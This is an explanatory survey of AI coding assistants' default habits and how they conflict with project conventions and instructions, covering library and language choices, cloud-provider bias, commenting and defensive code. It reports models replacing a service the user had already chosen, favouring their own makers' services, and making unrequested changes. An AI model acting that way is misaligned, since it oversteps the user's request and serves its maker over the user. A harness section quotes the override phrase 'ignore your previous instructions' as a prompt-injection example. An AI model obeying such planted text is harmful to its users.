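# Default Coding Habits in AI Coding Assistants and Their Conflicts with Project Conventions and Instructions

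## Defaults, project conventions and instructions

AI coding assistants are language models that write and edit code. Early ones completed the line a programmer was typing. Current coding agents use tools to read a repository's files, change them and run the tests. Most programming tasks have more than one correct solution, and the one an agent writes by default may not follow the project's conventions or the user's instructions.

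In the running example from *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a developer asks an agent to add an endpoint to a web application that keeps track of tasks. An endpoint is an address, and other programs can use this one to fetch the details of one task. The agent can make it return the task's ID as a number (`1`) or as a string of characters (`"1"`), and the paper's tests accept both.

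The model's default, precedent or an instruction can settle the matter. The default is what the model writes when neither the code nor an instruction decides the question, and here it is a number. Precedent is existing code in the repository that shows one way of making the choice. If the endpoints for creating, updating and listing tasks all return strings, the new one would fit in better by doing the same. An instruction can be in the user's request or in an instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent loads at the start of a session.

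A project convention is a way of writing code that one project has adopted, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Often the only evidence of a convention is precedent in the project's existing code. Papers on the subject often call a default a "prior" or "preference".

### How training and context combine

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word, a symbol or a fragment of one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and calculates again. The model's parameters store regularities from its training and stay fixed while it works, but the context, which is all the text available to the model as it writes, changes with every task. Precedent and instructions influence the model through the context. The default is what the model writes when the context leaves a choice open.

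Software engineers worked with a much simpler version of this picture before large language models existed. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) built models that only count token sequences. To estimate how likely token *d* is after *a b c*, such a model divides the number of times *a b c d* occurs in a body of code by the number of times *a b c* occurs with anything after it. They then measured how poorly the models predicted unseen text, in bits per token. English scored just under 8 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among slightly fewer than 256 equally likely tokens. Some Java projects scored below 2 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among fewer than four.

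Hindle and colleagues tested whether Java's rigid grammar could account for that by training a model on one Java project and trying it on nine others. The model always predicted code from the other projects less accurately than held-out code from its own, which suggests that each project has coding habits the language doesn't require.

In 2014 Tu, Su and Devanbu used this local repetition by adding a cache to the counting model. *On the “naturalness” of buggy code* (2016) explains that the model keeps one set of counts from a large body of code and another from the code nearby, then mixes the global and local estimates. The global estimate dominates when the preceding tokens have occurred only a few times nearby, and the local estimate comes to dominate as they recur.

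As a hypothetical example, suppose that 90% of comparable public code returns numeric IDs, every nearby handler returns strings, and the local estimate gets a weight of *H*/(*H* + 1), where *H* is the number of nearby occurrences. The model then gives a numeric ID a probability of 90% with no nearby occurrences, 45% with one, and about 23% with three.

Large language models learn from their training text how much weight to give nearby code, rather than using a separate cache and a fixed formula for the mix. Code within a human project is repetitive, so continuing the local pattern is usually a good prediction. How near a pattern is matters as well as how often it appears. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017) pointed out that code structures with particular local names recur inside their own nested scopes, and argued for models nested in the same way.

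Software can learn a project's habits if they are regular. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) distinguished "laws", the rules a team states and enforces, from "mores", the common practices that emerge without being stated. The paper's tool, Naturalize, learned naming and formatting habits from a codebase and proposed changes to code that didn't fit them. Its top suggestion for a name was right 94% of the time, and maintainers of open-source projects accepted 14 of the 18 patches based on its output. Naturalize recommended nothing where a codebase showed no consensus, but a coding agent must return the ID in some form, so it uses its default.

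### Where defaults come from

The obvious explanation for these defaults is that models train on very large amounts of public code and so favor the options that dominate there. If that were the only cause, defaults would vary between programming languages as their users' habits do, and models from rival companies would largely agree because they learned from much the same code. An even split between options in public code would also produce a roughly even split in the models' output.

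The four agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, built on models from two companies, shared the same default in all six choices. The frequency of those defaults in public code could explain this agreement, but it less easily explains why 359 of 360 runs took the default. Frequency alone would produce that result only if public code used the default almost as consistently in the same situation. It may, or later training may have strengthened a milder preference.

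Training data also differs from public code. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found that eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, strongly favoured Python when the prompt named no language. Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub, the main host of public code, until 2024, so training on a representative sample of GitHub should produce a more mixed choice of languages. Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers favour Python when they assemble the training data or in later training.

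Researchers cannot check whether a model's choice of ID type reflects its training data, because developers seldom disclose the exact code they train on. If a model's training corpus were open, researchers could count numeric and string IDs in comparable handlers and compare that ratio with the ratio in code the model writes when no ID type is specified. Retraining the model on a different mix of the two would be a better test, since a count can show only a correlation.

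A rival explanation is that defaults come mainly from later training. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on ratings of its answers, which come from people, other models or automatic checks. If this explanation is right, a default can change between the raw model and the finished product, and it should move towards what raters like even where public code more often does the opposite. A reward for passing tests cannot directly favour numbers over strings when both pass, so that preference would have to come from a rater that looks at the code itself. Such raters exist. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its published principles when ranking responses during training.

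The effects of human ratings and of frequency in the training data are hard to separate, though. In a human-subject study, *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) found that people's preferences between pieces of code align with the scores of a language model, which are higher for code that resembles its training data. Raters with ordinary tastes would then reinforce the habits a model had already learned from common code. The two causes could be separated only where raters prefer something other than what is most common in public code.

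The remaining possible explanation for these defaults is simplicity. Zhu and colleagues observed that all six defaults they measured were the most direct way to do the job. The agents returned the ID as the database stores it, sent the data without a wrapper, and named a field `completed` rather than `is_completed`. Each alternative added something that the task gave no reason to add. If simplicity explains the defaults, a model should pick the direct option even where most public code does not.

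That observation covers only six choices in one web framework and was made after the fact, and the direct option is probably also the common one. Some library results suggest the opposite. In the tests by Twist and colleagues, models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it, though the prompt required an external library, which weakens this evidence. Frequency remains the most plausible main cause, with data selection and later ratings adding to it, but the evidence is circumstantial.

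### What a harness puts before the model

A coding agent's model never receives a whole repository as input. The software around the model, called a harness, assembles its input and runs its tools. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes the behavior of two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

Claude Code's model first receives a system prompt written by the agent's maker. It then receives a user message containing the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project, followed by the project's instruction files. Claude Code introduces these files with a notice that they "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex CLI puts its files in the same kind of message and labels them as instructions, without the emphasis. The user's request comes after the instruction files. Existing code enters the input only when the agent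 opens a file, as tool output (the text that a tool returns), so precedent in unopened files has no influence.

Developers train models to rank text by its source, so where an instruction appears affects whether a model follows it. Under this training, known as the instruction hierarchy, system and user messages take priority over anything a tool returns. It is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which somebody hides a command such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or a file. When no instruction covers a question, agents do act on tool output, so precedent in a project's existing code can still displace a default.

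Xu and Wu think the same ranking explains why agents obey a stale rule, a line in an instruction file that no longer matches the project's code. In their view, agents follow the file because it arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. This is plausible, but agents might follow the rule wherever it appeared, because it states a choice explicitly, whereas a handler that returns strings only shows one. Zhu and colleagues found that agents followed a bare code example in the task description less reliably than a written rule in the same place, so form seems to matter as well as position. Giving agents the same written rule once as an instruction and once as tool output would show how much position adds.

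### Published rules on unstated preferences

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should treat these sources. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, lists several things a model should attend to besides the literal request. One is "background desiderata", the implicit standards that an answer should meet even if the user would not think to mention them. It gives the example of a user who probably does not want Claude to switch to a different coding language. An ID format that every existing endpoint shares seems to belong in the same category.

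Under the constitution, Claude should also not assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude has to judge whether the form of an ID is worth asking about, and an agent working unattended may have nobody to ask.

Under the constitution, Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool, but it should treat any instructions inside tool results as information rather than as commands. Claude can therefore learn about the project from existing code without treating that code as a source of commands. Applied strictly, this means that "Return IDs as strings" is an instruction when the harness loads it from CLAUDE.md but information when Claude finds it in some other document.

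OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, organised around a "chain of command" that gives each instruction a level of authority. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) directs its models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. Xu and Wu note that the Spec gives tool output no authority of its own. The first version already treated instructions inside tool outputs as information, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

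The chain of command also covers requests that leave out details. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model doing agentic work should fill in those details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, adds that an explicit instruction overrides an implicit one of equal authority. So even if the existing code counted as an implicit wish of the user, a written rule would take precedence over it. This would hold even for a stale rule, which also overrides the code if the code is treated as tool output, because tool output has low authority.

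### Why the preference stays hidden

Tests check what a program does, so those in the ID example accept either form, and a benchmark that counts passed tests gives both versions the same score. People reading the code do notice differences in convention. Allamanis and colleagues describe a change at Microsoft that had no functional problems, but a reviewer still asked for clearer names than `res` and `str`. About a third of the code reviews they examined contained feedback on conventions.

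The finished code does not show why the assistant wrote it that way. If the assistant's default and the project's existing handlers both favour numeric IDs, a numeric ID in new code could come from either. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to test cases where the two conflict, and some conflicts are more informative than others.

| Model's default | Existing handlers | Written rule | What the experimenter can learn |
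|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Number | None | Nothing: both sources lead to a number |
| Number | String | None | Whether precedent beats the default |
| Number | Number | String | Whether the rule beats default and precedent together |
| Number | String | Number | Whether precedent holds out; a number could come from the rule or from the default |

The last row can mislead anyone measuring whether agents follow written rules. An agent that ignored both the rule and the existing code would still return a number and appear fully compliant. Xu and Wu guarded against this by testing each of their 16 kinds of choice in both directions, so that a model's general preference favoured neither the file nor the code.

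## Libraries, languages and cloud services chosen by default

A model's default choice of library is easy to observe because code has to name the libraries it imports. Researchers can send a model the same request many times and count how often each library appears. The choice matters more to a project than the format of an ID, since changing a web framework or cloud service later can mean rewriting much of the code.

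Twist and colleagues studied these choices in the simplest setting, a single request to a model with no repository, system prompt or instruction file, so the task was the only part of the input that could favour one library over another. They took Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with reference solutions, and removed every task whose description named a library used in its reference solution. Eight models each answered the remaining 525 tasks three times.

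All eight models imported NumPy, pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts) most often. Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries across the 525 tasks. Twist and colleagues took this as a sign of low diversity, since Python has thousands of popular libraries. But the reference solutions used only 34 libraries between them, so the narrow range may come from the tasks as much as from the models.

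### NumPy where the reference solution does without it

The figures for NumPy are better evidence of a default. Models imported it for 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. That count must combine all eight models, because the highest count for a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was 165. Combining them inflates the count, because each task drew 24 responses and a single import among them was enough for the task to be included.

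The paper's headline figure, "up to 45%", has a different denominator, the number of tasks in which a given model imported NumPy. The figure is the percentage of those tasks whose reference solution does not use NumPy. For Haiku, that is 165 of 371 tasks.

| Figure | Tasks counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (192 of 305) | Those in which any of the eight models imported NumPy | Tasks whose reference solution lacks NumPy |
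| 25% to 54%, depending on the model | Those in which that model imported NumPy | The same 305 tasks |
| 35% to 45%, depending on the model | Those whose reference solution lacks NumPy | Tasks in which that model imported NumPy |

These figures do not prove that NumPy was unnecessary, because a reference solution is only one valid answer. GPT-4o-mini also never imported NumPy in 39 of the 220 tasks, even though their reference solutions include it. It used NumPy in 82% of the tasks where the reference did and 44% of those where it did not, so its choice depended partly on the task.

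A bigger problem is that the prompt requires an external library, one that does not come with Python. One sample task is to calculate the averages of some lists of random integers. Python's standard library can do this, but using it alone would have broken the instruction, and NumPy is a sensible way to comply.

Twist and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder with softer prompts. The models used the most common libraries about as often as before when the prompt made external libraries optional or did not mention them. They used them clearly less only when the prompt asked for the standard library alone "unless strictly necessary". The requirement to use a library therefore does not explain the preference, at least in these two models, and a plain instruction can weaken that preference. The check measured only how often the models used each library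 and did not repeat the comparison with the reference solutions.

The models also favoured older libraries over newer rivals. They used pandas in 58% of the computation tasks and never used Polars, a newer library for similar work. Twist and colleagues chose the rivals by how fast they were gaining stars, which GitHub users give to projects to bookmark them. Stars measure attention, so this shows that the models lagged behind fashion, but not that they chose badly.

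In a second test, each model wrote the initial code for five kinds of Python project, 100 times for each kind. For a database project, every model used the library SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its responses. For a web server, 88% of all responses used Flask and 9% used the newer FastAPI. But models can have different defaults where several libraries are well established. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose FastAPI more often than Flask, and it built every deep-learning project with PyTorch, while GPT-4o-mini nearly always used TensorFlow.

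### Python for projects that need speed

To test the preference for Python, Twist and colleagues described five projects for which they considered it a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform and a library for running tasks in parallel. They gave eight models prompts that named no language. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, so the paper's figure of 58% is a share of combinations, not responses. No response used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

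A user who asks for "initial code" may want a quick prototype, for which Python is a reasonable choice. The models' own recommendations are a useful check on that choice. Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best languages or libraries for the same projects, then compared that ranking with how often the model used each one.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If *C* pairs of items appear in the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs appear in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

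τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For a web server that handles many requests at once, GPT-4o-mini recommended Go first, JavaScript third and Python eighth, but its code used JavaScript most, then Python, then Go. Both rankings place JavaScript above Python but order the other two pairs differently, so tau for these three languages is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

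The paper's calculation also includes the languages that the model recommended but never used, which tie for last place in the usage ranking. With the standard correction for ties, the same example comes to about +0.31, because Go and JavaScript rank above most of the unused languages on both lists. Including or excluding unused options can therefore change the sign of the result.

None of the 40 correlations for languages was statistically significant, and only nine of the 40 for libraries were, with values from 0.41 to 0.73. Twist and colleagues concluded that a model's recommendations poorly predict the code it writes, but the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence for that. All eight models recommended SQLAlchemy first for the database project and then used it almost every time, yet none of those correlations was significant. When a model uses only one or two options, the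 usage ranking contains too little information to test whether it matches the recommendations.

Comparing only the top choices gives clearer evidence. A model's first recommendation was also the language it used most in just 7 of the 40 combinations. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models recommended C++ first, but seven used Python most.

One sentence added to the prompt could change these defaults by making the models state their recommendations before choosing a language. Twist and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder to list the best languages and use the list to choose one. The top recommendation then matched the most-used language in 8 of 10 cases, up from 3. GPT-4o-mini switched from always writing the trading platform in Python to always writing it in C++.

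The final version of the study appeared in 2026, but its models date from 2022 to late 2024, so its percentages don't show how often a current agent will choose NumPy or Python.

### Replacing a service the user had already chosen

In those experiments, the prompts left the choice to the models. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models would override a choice already in the user's code. One of the researchers had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a speech recognition program that used Dragonfly, an open-source framework. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech recognition service, which the researcher had not mentioned.

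Zhang and colleagues built 17,014 prompts around 30 scenarios, including speech recognition, payments and cloud hosting, and sent them to seven models. In one type of task, the model wrote code from a description alone. In the other five, it received code that already used a particular service and had to debug it, translate it from Python to Java, add unit tests, add a feature or remove code that did nothing.

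For code written from scratch, they measured how unevenly a model spread its choices with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. If *n* providers appear in a scenario, and *x*ᵢ is the number of times the model used the *i*-th provider, counting from the least used to the most used, then

GI = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ)

The score is 0 when use is spread evenly across providers and (*n* − 1)/*n* when all of it goes to one, which is 0.8 for five providers and 0.9 for ten. The median across models and scenarios was 0.80. In speech recognition, nearly 79% of the code used Google's services.

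Market share explains only part of this. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft Azure 23%. In the cloud-hosting scenario, Amazon's services appeared in just over 30% of the code, but Azure in only 2%.

When the prompt included code, the models changed the provider in only 11,582 of 571,057 responses (2.0%). The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 405B to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Debugging and translation, which often involve rewriting the code, produced the most replacements. When the task was to add tests or features, the models changed the provider in only 0.3% of responses.

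Some replacements may have been justified. GPT-4o wrote the supplied code, and nobody checked that it ran, so a model may sometimes have replaced a service because the code around it was broken. In translations to Java, models often switched to Apache or Spring software, which supports that language well. The pattern of replacement providers also differed from the pattern of providers the models chose when writing from scratch. The two should have been similar if defaults alone explained the replacements.

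### Attempts to stop the replacements

Zhang and colleagues tested several additions to the prompt on a smaller set that they had filled with prompts known to trigger replacements, so the starting rate was about 30% instead of 2%.

| Addition to the prompt | Average replacement rate across seven models |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Answer fairly and objectively | 44% |
| Do not change the service in the code | 20% |
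| Use this particular service (named) | 10% |

Asking for fairness increased the rate at which models replaced the user's service. The request does not mention that service, and a model could take it as an invitation to reconsider the choice. Naming the service worked best, cutting the rate by two thirds, but models still made some replacements when the prompt prohibited them.

For code written from scratch, asking for several versions that use different services was the only prompt addition that clearly spread the choices more evenly. It uses more tokens and leaves the user to choose between the versions.

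Users reviewing a response may not notice that the model has switched services. Zhang and colleagues showed 50 people with research or development experience prompts and responses in which this had happened, and 87% of their votes rated the responses acceptable. Some participants may have noticed the switch and not minded it. But when the researchers pointed out a switch from Dragonfly to Google, 66% of participants called it unnecessary.

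### Models that favour their own maker's services

The Gemini example suggests that a model might favour the company that made it. Other companies' models also often use Google's services, so a high share of Google code from Gemini is not enough to show this. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, therefore subtracted a baseline. They compared ten models whose makers sell cloud services, or have close ties to a company that does, with three that have no such link: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast. If Gemini chose Google in 50% of cases and the three unlinked models averaged 35%, the bias would be 15 percentage points.

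Across 20 scenarios in which several providers offered comparable services, six of the ten models showed a significant bias towards services affiliated with their own developers when they wrote code in a single response. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias, at 18.8 points. Showing the models a list of documented alternatives did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias grew when the models worked as agents and built a ten-file repository, reaching 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. To test whether the larger job explained the increase, Catal and colleagues had three models write all ten files in one response, without tools. Gemini then chose Google 43% of the time, compared with 79% as an agent. GPT-5.4 Mini hardly changed, so working as an agent strengthens the default more in some models than in others.

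An agent's early choices also influence its later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, it also chose Google 90% of the time in four later files, though those files did unrelated jobs such as translation or storage. This could simply reflect a constant preference for Google, so Catal and colleagues gave three of the models a first file that used a particular provider, or named that provider in the prompt. The models mostly used the same provider in the later files, and did so 20 to 28 percentage points more often when it was the model's own.

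### What agents choose in real and test projects

Most professional programming takes place in projects that already have a language, a framework and installed libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, submitted to public projects. About 30% of the pull requests imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency. In established projects, agents seem to face an open choice of library fairly rarely.

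The 1.3% may be too low. In TypeScript, Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 proposals, and those 9 added 95 in total, an average of more than ten each. The search may therefore have found mainly new projects and missed proposals that added a single library.

Twist and Zhang contrast the 3,988 external libraries that the agents imported with the narrow range in the earlier experiments. The comparison favours the agents because their work covered four languages and 1,832 repositories, each with its own needs and existing choices. The data do not show which libraries the users had asked for. Although the variety is good evidence that agents can work with many libraries, it is weak evidence that their defaults have broadened.

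The harness probably helps keep the model to a project's existing libraries. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, quotes a Claude Code system prompt that instructs the model to use those libraries and not to assume that even a well-known library is available. This instruction has less effect in a new project, which has few existing libraries to follow, so the model's defaults have more influence there.

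*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) is a study by Amplifying, a company that helps makers of developer tools get coding agents to use their products. The study put open questions such as "i need a database, what should i use" to Claude Code in four small starter projects, using three models, and collected 2,430 responses. Claude Code chose GitHub Actions in 94% of its picks for automated testing and release, and Stripe in 91% of its picks for payments. For hosting, it always recommended Vercel for the JavaScript web apps but usually recommended Railway for the Python one.

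The study's figures count the main recommendation in each response, although according to its introduction it recorded what Claude Code installed. Many prompts only asked for advice. Another Claude Code agent extracted the recommendations and found a clear one in 85% of responses. The company behind the study has a commercial interest in showing that agents' choices matter.

Some of the striking percentages rest on few answers. To connect a JavaScript app to its database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time, while the newer Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, a more recent library. The Opus figure comes from at most 15 answers, since one question was asked in five wordings, three times each, in one project. Ong's essay gives the number as 29, which is possible only if that count includes the Python project.

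The essay also states that custom code was the top pick in 12 of 20 categories, but in the study it appeared in 12 categories and led in only three. Ong argues that training data is the main cause of the choices, partly because rewording a question usually left the answer unchanged. That shows the preference is stable, but not what caused it.

Even so, these newer models often did not choose established libraries, whereas the models of 2024 and earlier in the older experiments did. None of the 88 recommendations for managing an app's state included Redux, a long-established library for that job. Defaults can change between model versions, so a team that relies on them may get different code after an upgrade.

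Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) repeated the exercise with Claude Fable 5. Custom code made up 21.4% of the model's picks, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. Ong and Vikati link the rise to greater capability, which is plausible because a stronger model can reliably write a small cache or login system. But Fable 5 was also trained on more recent data, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The existing project still had a large effect, as the most common pick changed with the type of project in 13 of 20 categories.

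Amplifying has since found that OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can also build apps, default to OpenAI's own platform over outside services. This is consistent with the bias that Catal and colleagues measured, but OpenAI may also have designed Dots to use its platform.

### When a person chooses an unfamiliar tool

A default matters less if users can easily replace it, and Willison (2026) argued in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* that they now can. He had expected coding agents to push programmers towards the tools most common in training data. In his experience, though, recent models in good harnesses work well with tools too new or too private to appear there. He tells the agent to read a new tool's help text before it starts. In an existing project, the agent studies examples in the code, then tests and corrects its own work.

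Willison separates how well a model works with a tool the user has chosen from which tools it recommends, and cites Ong and Vikati's study as evidence that models still have strong preferences. An agent may suggest Stripe whenever nobody names a payment service and still work competently with a rival the user has chosen.

Willison's evidence is personal experience, however, and he is an expert who knows which documentation to supply. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) tested assistants more broadly, on algorithmic problems in several languages and on larger web-development tasks, and found that they supported popular languages and frameworks better than less popular ones. The paper does not establish how much AI adds to the advantages that popular tools already had. To test Willison's claim directly, researchers would need to give current agents the same tasks with familiar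 and unfamiliar tools, and vary whether the agents can read the documentation.

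## Coding style in model-written code

Style covers the smaller choices in code, such as how to name a variable, whether to explain a line in a comment, and how to handle errors. Researchers cannot count these the way they count imported libraries, so they usually compare a model's solution with a person's for the same task. They discard solutions that fail the tests, because a difference between working and broken code may be a mistake rather than a style choice. Then they sort the remaining differences into types.

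### Differences from one human solution

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) built an early taxonomy this way. It collected ten answers from each of five models for each of 230 Python tasks in CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from open-source projects. The models, now old, were GPT-4, CodeLlama-7B, StarCoder2-7B and two sizes of DeepSeekCoder. Only GPT-4 had been trained to follow instructions.

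Of the 11,500 answers, 2,077 passed the tests, and 1,557 of those were distinct. The researchers then read the distinct answers and removed 286 that were wrong despite passing, 19 with useless extra code, and 73 that matched the human style. The wrong answers made up 18% of the distinct ones, so passing the tests is weak evidence that an answer differs from human code only in style.

Three annotators compared the remaining 1,179 answers with the human solutions line by line, without knowing which model had written each answer. They sorted the differences into 24 types in five groups.

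| Group | Example of a difference | Differences per 100 valid answers, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Statements and expressions | Calling a different function for the same job | 73 |
| Formatting | Leaving out blank lines between blocks | 52 |
| Fault tolerance | Checking the input or not | 24 |
| Control flow | Using a `for` loop instead of a `while` loop | 18 |
| Semantics | Naming a variable `i` instead of `index` | 8 |

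Depending on the model, between 66% and 90% of valid answers differed from the human solution in at least one way, with GPT-4 having the highest rate. Two programmers solving the same task would also differ. The researchers had two people write new solutions to 42 of the tasks and found that the taxonomy's 24 types still covered every difference. This supports the taxonomy but does not measure how often people differ from each other, so it is unclear how much of the 90% is peculiar to models.

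The most common type was the choice of function. In 6.6% of cases, the human solution called a helper from the project's repository and the model did the job some other way. One project had a function for checking how a file name begins, but the models used Python's built-in `startswith`. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suspect the models had no information about the helper. Current agents can search the repository for helpers, so this figure is probably a poor guide to their behavior.

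### Preferences in words and in code

Asking a model about its style would take much less work than annotating its code. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' answers about style match the code they write. Its dataset contains 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. In each pair, both snippets solve the same problem but differ on one of four axes. Commenting is the share of lines that are comments, and modularity is the number of functions and modules per line. Readability combines several features, such as line length and the number of loops. Complexity is how fast running time and memory use grow with the size of the input. It is an odd fit for a study of taste, since an algorithm that scales better is often the better one.

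For each pair of opposing styles, 13 models chose once between two descriptions, such as "use minimal commenting" and "use extensive commenting", and once, in a separate session, between two code snippets showing those styles. Random choices would agree about half the time. The three commercial models' choices agreed much less often, so these models usually chose one style from the descriptions and the opposite style from the snippets.

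| Model | Choice in words matched choice in code | Same option chosen after the order was swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 25% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B looks consistent only because it chose by position. It never picked the same option again when the researchers swapped the order. Position may also explain part of the commercial models' low scores. A model that tends to pick the first of two descriptions and the second of two snippets will seem to contradict itself even if it has no preference about comments. Forgetting does not explain the low scores, because each of the three commercial models was even less consistent when both questions came in one conversation.

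A developer who asks a model whether it comments heavily should therefore not rely on the answer, just as the libraries a model recommends are a poor guide to the ones it uses. Code that the model wrote without style instructions is better evidence. The experiment doesn't include any such code, because the models only chose between finished snippets.

### Comments

Coding agents vary widely in how many comments they write, though developers often complain that assistants write too many. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured the code that five agents and a comparison group of people added to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. In the median pull request, comments made up 7.6% of the lines Claude Code added, 6.5% for GitHub Copilot and 4.2% for Cursor. The median was zero for Codex, Devin and people, so at least half of the pull requests from each added no comment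 lines.

Size may explain part of the gap, because a longer change is more likely to contain a comment somewhere. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52. But size cannot explain the difference between Copilot and Codex, whose pull requests were similar in length, at 76 and 63 lines.

The harness could account for some of this behavior, since its system prompt may include rules about comments. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes internal transcripts in which a single request gave Claude Code conflicting instructions, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those scores can stay the same while the number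 of comments changes, so the habits of 2025 may not carry over to these models.

Comments can also affect whether the code works, since each one becomes part of the context for the lines after it. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) compared 88 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and found no link between a model's commenting habits and the share of problems it solved on the first attempt. Suppressing comments, however, lowered the success of some models by up to 14.5% and helped others. A project that wants few comments might do better to have the agent delete them once the code works.

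### Defensive error handling

Defensive code checks inputs and catches errors to guard against failure. Developers complain that models add guards against things that cannot happen. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, provides the most direct recent measurement. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, each with the human fix. Two language models labeled the reasons for the extra length in model-written fixes that passed the tests but were longer than the human ones.

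The judges labelled 20–30% of these fixes overly defensive, 20–30% excessively documented, and about 10% over-engineered. Wordy code (around 60%) and unrequested changes (50–65%) were much more common. One fix could have several labels.

These percentages leave out every fix that was as short as the human one. The judges' instructions also described the human fix as minimal and optimal, and required them to give at least one reason for the extra length. A sensible check that the human programmer left out would therefore count as overly defensive.

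Other studies found too little defensive code. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) rated an average of 43.1% of model-written code as less robust than the human version. The causes included missing null checks and error handling. Nogueira and Vieira (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, found that generated code often omits basic input validation, but they examined only code that had failed to compile or run, where missing checks are likely to be overrepresented. Among answers that passed their tests, Wang, Jiang and colleagues judged the models' code at least as robust as the human code in 94.2% of cases.

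The complaints that models write too many checks and too few could both be right if models guard against impossible cases and miss likely ones. To test that, researchers would have to label each check in a program as needed or unneeded.

Anthropic and OpenAI have seen enough of this habit to write instructions against it. Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt* for Claude Opus 4.5, reproduced in a public prompt library, rules out error handling for "scenarios that can't happen" and limits validation to data from users or outside services. OpenAI's prompt text for GPT-5.3-Codex rules out broad try/catch blocks, which catch every kind of error, and "success-shaped fallbacks", which hide a failure behind a normal-looking result. Neither text gives figures for how often the models do this, and both companies have since released newer models.

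### Abstraction and duplication

According to *Official Claude Prompting*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's advice, Claude Opus 4.5 tends to create extra files, unnecessary abstractions (functions, classes or layers that gather logic for other code to use) and flexibility that the user did not request. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that 10% of longer fixes were over-engineered, which modestly supports this claim. The figure may be too low because they removed all newly created files before the comparison.

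In measurements of larger programs, agents show the opposite fault. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write programs and then extend their own code through three to eight stages, and compared the results with 473 human-written Python repositories on two measures. One of these, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. It averaged 44% in the agents' code and 19% in the human-written code.

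The other measure, which they call erosion, shows how far complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function *f* gets a mass

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 16 lines and a CC of 5, and another with 100 lines and a CC of 20. Their masses are 20 and 200, so erosion is 200/220, or 91%. Agents averaged 68% and people 34%.

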